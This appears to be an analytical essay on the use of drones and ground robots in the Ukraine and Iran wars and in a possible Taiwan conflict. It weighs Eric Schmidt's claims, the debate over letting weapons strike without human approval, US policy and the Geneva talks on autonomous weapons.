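The best example of a machine holding ground comes from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. In 2025 one of its robots, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days without any Ukrainian losses, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away and used drones overhead to locate the Russians, so no soldier had to live at the intersection. Small Wars Journal puts the robot's price at $10,000 to $30,000.

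However, the unit's commander said that the robot needed servicing every two days, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. Either people went forward to the robot more than 20 times or the robot left its post and came back to them. The position therefore still needed a crew within reach, even though no soldiers were stationed there. The only source for this account is the corps that ran the operation.

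In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not say where. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that this may have been an operation by the Khartia Brigade. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security officer, told The Moscow Times that it was probably "a small, secondary position" but that a larger one might follow (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

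Soldiers can surrender to a robot, but somebody then has to search them, guard them and treat their wounds. Machines can also kill people sheltering indoors, as three drones and two ground robots did to the five Russians near Dobropillia. Making sure a building is empty is harder, particularly when the enemy lives in cellars and tunnels. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that soldiers can climb, jump and wade through obstacles that stop a vehicle on wheels or tracks. In Kostiantynivka, fighting from building to building has gone on for more than a year.

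The largest known attack by machines alone failed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the robots. He expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. The cost supports his view, since 28 robots would be worth $280,000 to $840,000 at the price of the Droid, while a failed infantry assault of the same size could have killed 28 people. Schmidt's claim that an army can accept losing machines in the kill zone therefore looks right, but whether large numbers of machines can cross that zone is still uncertain.

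Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi commands the 3rd Army Corps, which has more experience with robots than most. He has estimated that units that make full use of them could cut their need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and eventually by up to 80%, a cut that would still leave at least a fifth of the infantry in place.

### Drone operators as targets

When a remotely controlled robot replaces an infantryman in a trench, another soldier still has to steer it. RAND notes that such robots therefore do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. However, the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

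But operators are often still inside the kill zone. The Droid's operator was about 10 kilometres from his robot, and a pilot flying a drone on a 10-kilometre cable can't be farther from it than that. RAND estimates that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Drone pilots have therefore gone underground like the infantry. Maurin writes that they come to the surface to launch and that drones now enter dugouts and tunnels to hunt them.

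Drone pilots are attractive targets because each may fly several drones a day and is slow to replace. Killing a pilot therefore prevents many later attacks, while shooting down a drone prevents only one. Schmidt wrote in February that each side was withdrawing its most valuable people from the front. He wrote in the same column that new drones have a longer range, which widens the area in which the enemy can find those people. A crew that moves back 5 kilometres is no safer if the kill zone has grown by the same distance.

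Satellite links could move operators out of reach altogether. According to Noone, Starlink has let Ukrainians keep control of ground robots for much longer than radio did. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at RUSI, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. If they succeed, operators will have to come closer again, or ground robots will have to navigate churned-up ground by themselves, which is difficult even with the latest machine vision.

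### The ground Ukraine regained in 2026

For most of the war, drones have been better at stopping advances than at making them. In May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that, for the first time since 2023, Ukraine was liberating more territory than it was losing, according to The Wall Street Journal. In October Russia lost 167.14 square kilometres and captured 139.85. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) cites Black Bird Group figures showing that the area under Russian control shrank by another 88 square kilometres in November and by 257 over three months.

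The most relevant of these gains came from Operation Vivaldi, near Lyman in the Donetsk region. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) reports that ground robots broke into Russian lines, disrupted the defences and cleared the way for infantry, and credits the operation with liberating dozens of square miles. This closely matches Schmidt's prediction that machines would go in first and people would follow. ISW also considers the operation important because it removed a Russian bulge in the front line from which Russia had planned to encircle Sloviansk from the north.

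Vivaldi is therefore the strongest evidence so far for the half of Schmidt's claim about people, although soldiers entered the battle later rather than leaving it. It was also only one operation, and Russia was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them, so it is hard to tell how much of the ground the robots won and how much Russia could no longer defend. The Cipher Brief's two writers are sympathetic observers. One fought alongside Ukrainian forces, and the other, Kirichenko, has long argued that drones are changing the war.

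Those two explanations overlap, because drones caused most of the Russian losses. Drones may win ground slowly, by killing so many enemy soldiers that infantry can eventually advance. A Western official told Bloomberg that Russia could not replace November's losses without a wider mobilization. If that is right, Schmidt may have been too pessimistic in February when he saw no tipping point.

The gains are still tiny, at 257 square kilometres or about 0.04% of Ukraine, and they had slowed by the end of November. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength, but found that Ukraine had gained nothing in the last week of the month, after gaining 61 square kilometres in the previous three weeks. That week Russia gained more than twice its recent weekly average on the approaches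 to Dobropillia and Druzhkivka, where it was making its main effort. The ground was also beginning to freeze, which makes it easier for both crewed and uncrewed vehicles to move.

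## Whether a person must approve each strike

An army that sends machines in first also has to decide whether any of them may kill without a person's approval. Schmidt expects armies to allow some strikes without it. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty to limit such strikes.

### The asymmetry of restraint

Jamming is one reason Schmidt expects people to move from approving each shot to supervising. He gave Gardels a second, which he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones need authorization for every shot and the enemy's don't, "the more cautious side risks losing and its soldiers dying". He doubts that democracies can keep that requirement for long.

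He calls this "an important warning" and wants governments to understand the danger before they face it. But he offered Gardels no way to avoid it with ordinary weapons, so in effect he predicts that restraint will fail.

A side that stops requiring human approval may gain less than Schmidt suggests. Jajcay's FPV team lost 31% of its sorties to jamming, but terminal guidance could have saved some of those with a person still approving the target. Removing approval would have helped only when the drone lost its link before anyone had chosen a target. If that was true of half the jamming losses, drones that chose their own targets would have saved about 15 sorties in every hundred, minus any in which they chose wrongly. The gain would be larger on long flights beyond the reach of a cable, and against a mass of incoming drones, when a person has only seconds to decide.

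An army that lets weapons strike without a person's approval puts its own side at risk. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that hastily fielded autonomous weapons could hit American or allied troops. He added that an adversary might tamper with the weapons to cause such an accident, because the United States could then lose its bases or flight rights in the country where it happened.

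A weaker form of Schmidt's argument holds despite these doubts, because he says only that the permissive side "is perceived as having the advantage". A government that fears falling behind may drop its restraint even if keeping it would have put the government at only a slight disadvantage.

American planners already seem to reason this way. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine with a larger role for AI. According to a fuller account of that report in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, people start every action under the current rules, but the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik's wording calls for some caution because the outlet has an obvious interest in making American policy look reckless.

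### Whether Schmidt changed his mind

Schmidt used to ask for more human control than he now expects. Around 2024 he spoke at a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. According to Jaworek, who runs its nuclear policy programme, Schmidt called keeping a human in the loop a vital safeguard for nuclear weapons, drones and other autonomous weapons. He said that AI systems "make mistakes" and that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk". He also wanted treaties, starting with a promise not to test anything in secret.

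In December 2024 Schmidt was still calling for "meaningful human control". That phrase is looser than "in the loop", because a supervisor with enough time and information to stop an attack might satisfy it. By June 2026 he was insisting on human control only for nuclear weapons.

Schmidt's forecast has clearly changed, but his preference may not have, since he never told Gardels that he would welcome the move to supervision. But he no longer asked for the safeguard he had once called vital, and by then his company was selling a drone that can finish an attack without its operator.

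### Poison gas and landmines

Schmidt compares the danger to poison gas in the First World War, a weapon that he says "everyone agreed beforehand should never be used". He says that once one side had used it, the other could not resist the pressure to use it too.

This is a fair account of 1915, although the agreement was narrower than he suggests. Signatories of the 1899 Hague declaration promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The United States refused to sign. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches, which arguably did not break the promise as worded. Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos five months later.

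Schmidt leaves out what happened next. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many countries reserved the right to reply in kind. Italy then used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas in China. But in the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks and largely kept them off the battlefield. (Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps, where no enemy could retaliate.)

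The law alone can't explain this restraint, because the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Fear of retaliation mattered more. Each of the four powers could have gassed the others' troops and cities, while Ethiopia and China could not reply in kind. Gas had also become less useful. Soldiers had masks, the wind could turn, and contaminated ground slowed any army advancing over it. The rule was also simple. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that both sides can recognize "no gas" as a line without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much.

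Most of this doesn't apply to drones that choose their own targets. Piloted drones already hunt soldiers, who would have little more to fear from drones without pilots, so a threat to retaliate would deter less. Unlike masks, which made gas less useful, jamming makes autonomy more useful. Breaches are also much harder to detect. A cloud of chlorine was unmistakable, but the reported "Terminator mode" attack near Chasiv Yar stayed secret for about two years. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to examine wreckage and code to work out what the Russian drone's software had decided.

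Landmines are a closer comparison, because a mine also kills without anyone approving the victim. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Those five departures support Schmidt's argument better than the history of poison gas does. Five democracies gave up a restraint that a dangerous neighbour had never accepted. But each had kept to it for more than a decade, and most members have stayed. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise hold for a long time in most countries and fail first in those that feel most threatened.

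### The legal and moral objections

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would allow certain types to fire without a person approving each shot. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others within limits on their targets, area and time of operation. Such a rule could permit an interceptor that automatically attacks Shahed drones, but it would ban a drone that searches a wood for infantry. The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the November talks, described the aim as "meaningful human control over the use of force".

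The first legal objection is that software may not be able to tell fighters from civilians, which Ukraine's 70% detection rate does not measure. The laws of war also prohibit attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier can gain that protection in a moment. A drone would have to recognize raised hands, or a soldier who has dropped his rifle, through a shaking camera in the last seconds of a dive.

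Proportionality is harder still, because it requires judgment rather than recognition. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no fixed formula for comparing the two. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on who is about to cross it, and a drone overhead may have no way to get that information.

Supporters of autonomy reply that a commander can make this judgement beforehand for a particular area and period, as commanders do when they order artillery fire. That works if the area stays empty of civilians, but much less well if the drone searches for an hour and a bus arrives in the meantime.

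Critics also fear that nobody will answer for mistakes. A commander who sent out a drone in good faith may not have intended or foreseen what it hit, and criminal law usually requires one or the other. A US Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This settles who must explain a bad strike to the department, but not whether a court could convict anyone. The problem is smaller when the software decides little. If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, people chose the petrol station, so responsibility is easy to assign.

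Gallego makes a political objection, telling NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". Campaigners often base this objection on casualties, arguing that leaders will start more wars if they lose machines instead of soldiers. That argument is an objection to Schmidt's whole plan to send machines first, because a piloted drone spares its owner's soldiers just as well as an autonomous one, so a rule about who approves each strike would not answer it. Russia's record also suggests that heavy losses do little to restrain some governments.

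The last objection is that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm", as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, put it. On this view, even a machine that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed, because no one had considered whether they should die. Many people share this intuition, but ordinary war often falls short of the standard too. Gunners fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone, and Ukraine's drone crews earn points for each kill. If armies applied Gillibrand's principle consistently, it would rule out much more than autonomous drones.

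### The $500 drone and the bystander

Schmidt responds to concerns about civilian harm by saying that FPV drones with trained operators have caused "minimal collateral damage in the engagements I've seen", far less than massed artillery would.

For a single strike on a known target, he is almost certainly right. An FPV drone carries a small charge, and its pilot can turn it away at the last moment if a child walks into view. The UN's human rights monitors recorded more than 8,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2022, when artillery did most of the killing, and 2,514 in 2025. But much of that drop comes from the siege of Mariupol and other fighting in large cities, so drones can't account for all of it.

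The figures for drones themselves are much worse for his case. According to the same monitors, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 the year before. They caused about a quarter of all civilian casualties. (The higher figure of 1,376 deaths that UNN gives for 2025 appears to cover drones of every range.)

Accuracy explains part of the increase. No army would fire a dozen shells at one man on a bicycle, but a $500 drone makes him a practical target. Accuracy protects bystanders only if the pilot wants to spare them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, following people on foot and in cars, and that these killings were crimes against humanity.

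Schmidt's observations come mainly from visits to Ukrainian units, which had good reason to show him careful strikes. Between February 2022 and April 2025, 89% of the civilian casualties that the UN attributed to short-range drones occurred in territory held by Ukraine, where Russia was attacking. That suggests Ukrainian crews harm far fewer civilians than Russian crews do, although UN monitors can't work freely in Russian-occupied areas and must miss some cases there.

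The drone attacks in Kherson are also a problem for Schmidt's opponents, because the pilots could see their victims and chose to kill them. Human approval can prevent a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a person who intends to commit a crime. These numbers can't settle the argument for either side, because hardly any of the drones they cover chose their own targets. It would be useful to compare civilian casualties per hundred strikes by piloted and self-targeting drones in similar places, but nobody has published such a comparison.

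### The nuclear exception

Schmidt insists that people must continue to take part in decisions about nuclear weapons. He gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre outside Moscow in September 1983. The system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites to give a false alarm.

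Schmidt worries more that a machine will work "exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it" than that it will break down. He also fears that AI could weaken deterrence, even without controlling a launch, by finding the hidden submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee a country can strike back.

His point about bad data applies to conventional weapons too. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school that its records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped organize 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of that campaign. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the school.

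A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, but each still needs enough time to question what the screen shows. Petrov could overrule his system because he had a few minutes and knew roughly what a real attack would look like. An officer who relies on the same outdated database as the software to approve targets has neither the time nor the knowledge to overrule it, so the approval is only a formality.

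Nuclear weapons differ from other weapons in the scale of the harm they cause, and even a slow decision to use them can deter an attack. A country gains little from letting a machine decide to launch if its submarines can retaliate hours later, so rivals can more easily agree to keep people in control. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the American military to let AI make that decision.

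### American, Ukrainian and Russian rules

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The main rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", meaning that no single level applies to every case. According to Breaking Defense, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

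The directive's requirements depend on how a drone works. It doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including by wire, so it appears not to cover an FPV drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target. A drone on terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, because a person has identified the target. Weapons that select their own targets generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the U.S. Department of Defense can waive this review in an emergency. All the weapons the directive covers must be shown to work "under realistic conditions", according to a department summary. Gallego adds that the directive limits where they operate and requires a way to stop them.

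The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is less strict, because it allows a commander to exercise judgement when launching a weapon and leave the choice of target to the weapon's software.

These rules may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition is very close to Schmidt's idea of a person on the loop, and the phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum.

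Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was not too worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already voted for something similar in a draft bill, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This wording is as vague as the directive's, but a defence secretary could not delete it from a law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

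Someone also has to check that the military follows the rules. Congressional auditors found that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give such an office many more weapons to examine.

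Ukraine says it keeps a human in the loop, but its former defence minister has acknowledged tests in occupied Crimea of a drone that chooses its own targets. Russia appears to have used such drones over a city. Both armies have thus let drones attack without human supervision in at least a few cases, as Schmidt's argument about jamming would predict. Yet most of their drones still have pilots, even though both sides have strong incentives to remove them. So far, the software's limits have probably held autonomy back more than any rule has.

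### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 member countries can block a decision.

The members met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. The week before, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the meeting, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)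 reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal sessions.

The members agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and the text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which countries could regulate instead. This approach has a similar form to the Red Cross proposal but does not yet match its content.

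Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The technology can change a lot in two years, and NORDA's lock-on distance grew fivefold in less time. Any single member can still block the final text in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s. Such a treaty could take effect sooner and cover more, but it would probably leave out the United States, Russia and Israel. It would bind the countries that were already cautious, which is the asymmetry Schmidt describes. It could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, and give its members a common standard for the drones they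 buy from companies like his.

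## Whether Ukraine's experience carries over to other wars

Schmidt told Gardels that much American military spending rests on "assumptions Ukraine has already disproven". His claim holds only if America's next war resembles Ukraine's. Four features of the war in Ukraine make cheap drones more useful there than they might be elsewhere.

The front in Ukraine is long and hardly moves. Crews can dig in, learn the terrain and store drones near their launch points, and a weapon that works slowly has months to wear the enemy down. A war along a fortified border between evenly matched armies, such as the one between North and South Korea, could produce similar conditions. A fast campaign would not produce them, at least until it stalled, because crews would have to keep moving.

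The distances in Ukraine are short enough that a drone pilot can reach the enemy from a cellar 10 kilometres away, and a lorry can bring more drones overnight. Armies that fight on land usually end up this close, but the war that American planners worry about most would be fought largely at sea.

Neither side controls the air over Ukraine, so Russian jets can't circle there looking for drone crews and workshops. The United States and Israel usually win control of the air early, so this feature of the war is the least likely to recur in theirs.

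Ukraine's drone factories are close behind the front line, and their engineers can talk to a unit and change its drones within days. An American force in the Pacific would be an ocean away from its factories.

The 2026 war with Iran had none of these features in its first five weeks. There was no land front, most targets were more than 100 kilometres from the launch sites, and American and Israeli aircraft flew over Iran largely unhindered and bombed its drone factories. If cheap drones mattered even there, Schmidt's claim applies well beyond Ukraine.

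### The drones Iran launched

American and Israeli strikes began the war on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf Arab states. By the ceasefire of 7 April, Iran and its allied militias had launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones, half of them at the United Arab Emirates, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*.

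Drones made up 71% of the strikes recorded in the first week of Iran's campaign, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. That supports Schmidt, but the share varied with the target. Iran used mostly drones against the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while 68% of its strikes on Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, were missiles. CSIS infers that Iran kept missiles for targets where it wanted speed or a more certain result. That is closer to the sceptics' view that cheap and expensive weapons serve different purposes.

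Defenders stopped about 90% of the drones. The UAE reported a rate above 95% for its own defenses, but Fainberg and Fadlon warn in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* that wartime censorship makes this hard to verify. By March, the UAE had also become less willing to share its interception rates, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026).

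Most of the known defences were expensive. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from a Washington institute that favours close US–Israeli military ties, gives much of the credit to the Patriot and THAAD missile batteries, aircraft carriers and 200 fighters the United States moved to the region before the war. The Americans and their allies fired hundreds of Patriots, and perhaps thousands, at Iranian missiles and drones before they relied more on attack helicopters and machine guns, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Former pilots told Defense One (2026) that hunting drones with jets was dangerous and, with current tactics, unsustainable. Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in the crowded sky.

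The interception rate supports the sceptics because it shows that a rich defender with traditional weapons can stop nine in ten cheap drones for five weeks, but the difference in cost supports Schmidt. At $20,000 to $50,000 each, the 4,400 drones would have cost Iran $88 million to $220 million. In March alone, the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency arms package for the UAE, at least 38 times as much, though part of it was for stopping ballistic missiles.

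### What got through

About 440 drones got past the defences. Iran's drones and missiles together cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17%, paralysed commercial shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and raised commodity prices around the world, according to the Washington Institute. Nearly 70% of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for oil facilities or the country's oil-rich Eastern Province, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

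Fainberg and Fadlon rate the defence more highly, judging that the UAE kept its infrastructure and financial business running with little disruption and so denied Iran its main aims. That may be true of the UAE, but its air defences could not reopen the strait. Shipping stopped even though most of the drones failed, much as in Schmidt's example of a 97% defence.

Russia launched more than 10,000 drones of the same family at Ukraine over nearly the same period, and Ukraine intercepted a similar share, so more than twice as many must have got through there. Yet the attacks in the Gulf did far more harm to the world economy. The Washington Institute attributes this to distance, since critical targets in the Gulf lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iran's launch sites. But if a similar share got through in both places, distance can't explain much of the difference. The targets probably matter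 more, because a few hits on gas plants and tankers can move world prices, while the damage from a hit on a Ukrainian power station falls mostly on Ukrainians.

The damage in the Gulf is good evidence that cheap drones can put pressure on a rich and exposed economy, but much weaker evidence that they win battles. Six days into the war, Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, called Iran's attacks "harassing fire" and "not militarily significant" in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*. But he expected a closed strait to put heavy political pressure on Washington, which may have been all Iran needed.

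### What air power achieved

American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran's drones at their source on a scale that neither side in Ukraine has managed. At the end of March the US military said it had damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's drone factories and machinery and half of its stocks, launch equipment and trained crews. It also said that launches had fallen by more than 90%. Later American estimates put the damage to Iran's drone arsenal and industry at up to 85%, though some news reports in March had said that US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third.

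The drop in launches is the best evidence for Bronk's argument that an army with air superiority needs drones less and can do more to stop the enemy's. But the bombing did not stop the launches entirely. Iran dispersed its launchers and hid drones in tunnels and civilian buildings. In early April, Iran and its allies were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day, and on the day of the ceasefire they launched about 137, more than the daily average for the war.

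Kendall was not surprised that launchers were hard to find. "A truck's a truck," he told ChinaTalk. He had worked at the Pentagon during the 1991 Gulf War and doubted that American aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher before it fired.

The ceasefire did not end the attacks either. On 5 June American forces shot down four drones heading for the strait, and hours later Iran fired seven ballistic missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East. Iran attacked its Arab neighbours again in November after a two-month lull (PBS News, *Iran fires at U.S. facility in Bahrain as Tehran resumes strikes*, 2026). On 17 November it fired drones at an American radar in Bahrain (Abdallah and Choukeir, *Iran attacks US military radar system in Bahrain with drones*, 2026).

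Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, goes further than Schmidt and argues that the United States lost the war because it lacked a large drone force. He thinks tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day could have covered Iran's coast, hunted its launchers and perhaps kept the strait open. This is speculation, and the numbers are far beyond what the United States could supply. By late August, the Pentagon had received fewer drones from the first round of Drone Dominance than Ferguson's force would have used in a day.

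In November, Iran's leaders dropped their self-imposed limit of 2,000 kilometres on missile range, according to Al-Monitor's *How war has shifted Iran's missile ambitions beyond the Middle East* (2026). The announcement was partly meant to frighten enemies, but it suggests that Iran, which has gained the most from cheap drones outside Ukraine, still wants bigger weapons as well.

### Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be the hardest test of Schmidt's claim. The Taiwan Strait is 170 kilometres wide, far beyond the range of an FPV drone. A Hornet could cross it, but its 5-kilogram charge would do little damage to a warship. American bases are much farther from Taiwan. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), based on a two-day wargame on underwater drones held in November 2025, puts the most useful range for American ones at over 1,000 kilometres. Longer-range drones cost more,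 so the Americans could afford fewer of them.

Taiwan is better placed to use drones, because an invader has to come within their range. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) propose a four-layer defence that uses cheaper weapons as the ships get closer. Pettyjohn had judged in 2024 that drones had not transformed the war in Ukraine.

| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
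|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Damage ships and use up their defensive missiles |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, attack drones in salvos of 15 to 20 | Slow and scatter the landing craft |
| Last 5 km | FPV drones with terminal guidance, rockets, short-range missiles | Hit landing craft during a run of about ten minutes |
| The beach | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles, armed ground robots | Pin down the troops who land |

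In the last 5 kilometres the fighting would look much like Ukraine's. Farther out, cheap drones would be less effective. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that 100 Shahed-type drones fired at the fleet would hit only two or three ships, but that the salvo would damage about ten if Taiwan added 50 Harpoon cruise missiles. This combination would be a naval version of Bronk's mixed force. The drones would help by making the ships fire at everything and run out of interceptors, but the missiles would account for most of the hits.

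Wargames suggest the same thing. In one run of a CSIS game in which Taiwan fought alone, China occupied Taipei and lost 16% of its amphibious ships. *Closing the Taiwan Strait Deterrence Gap*, by McKinney, Oltman and Conception, describes a series of games played at the US Air Force's Air University in 2023 and 2024 that gave Taiwan a redesigned force. In some runs, Taiwan stopped the invasion and destroyed up to 75% of China's amphibious forces. These games also gave Taiwan a little outside help, so the new weapons may not explain the whole difference.

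The new force would cost $14.6 billion, but the budget is not what one would expect from Schmidt's argument. Almost half the money would go to air defence, and the flying drones cost about $6 million each. The cheapest weapons, 900 drone boats and underwater drones at $221,000 to $500,000 each, account for less than 2% of the budget. They might do a lot of damage for that price, but McKinney and colleagues do not report how many ships each weapon sank.

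China could also blockade Taiwan instead of landing troops. *Lights Out*, a CSIS report published in July 2025, found from 26 war games that a blockade would cause serious hardship in Taiwan, especially by cutting its energy supply, but would be risky for China because it could grow into a large war. Short-range drones would be much less useful against a blockade, since the ships could stay well offshore.

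Supply is an even bigger problem than distance. Taiwan can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, fewer than Ukraine planned to make on an average day in 2025. It avoids Chinese parts, which raises its costs, and in a war China would try to cut off parts from other countries. Ferguson cites an estimate that Chinese manufacturers will make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. Many of those are presumably civilian, but China would still start with the advantage in a war fought with large numbers of cheap drones.

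Taiwan is trying to catch up on drones, and on 27 August its parliament passed a drone budget of about $7.5 billion, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026*. The government wants more than 200,000 aerial drones by 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Ukraine would make that many in 16 days at its planned 2025 production rate.

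Kendall accepts much of Schmidt's claim. He expects automated forces to become "the norm" and thinks the United States must win a race with China to build them. But he thinks Iran is the wrong war to learn from, because China has a large fleet, a strong air force and long-range rockets that can hit American bases. Kendall once worked on this problem with Bob Work, whom Schmidt likes to quote. When Work said the future was robots, Kendall replied that this "doesn't tell you what to build". Their team required range, autonomy and a price low enough to buy in quantity, and Ukraine's cheapest drones meet only the price requirement.

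He also complains that the American services treat uncrewed systems as an addition to their existing forces. His plan for the Air Force made uncrewed aircraft the larger part of the force, with one fighter pilot directing several of them. The plan is closer to Schmidt's view than to that of most generals, but it keeps a pilot in the air and uses aircraft very different from a $500 drone.

### Poland and the "drone wall"

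Europe's eastern border is more like Ukraine. *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) describes how about two dozen Russian drones crossed into Poland in September 2025 and forced four airports to close, including Warsaw's largest. The Polish government and the European Union called the incursion deliberate, while NATO's secretary general was more cautious. NATO responded with patrols that relied mainly on fighter jets. Romania was still using F-16s in July 2026, when it shot down three drones in three days.

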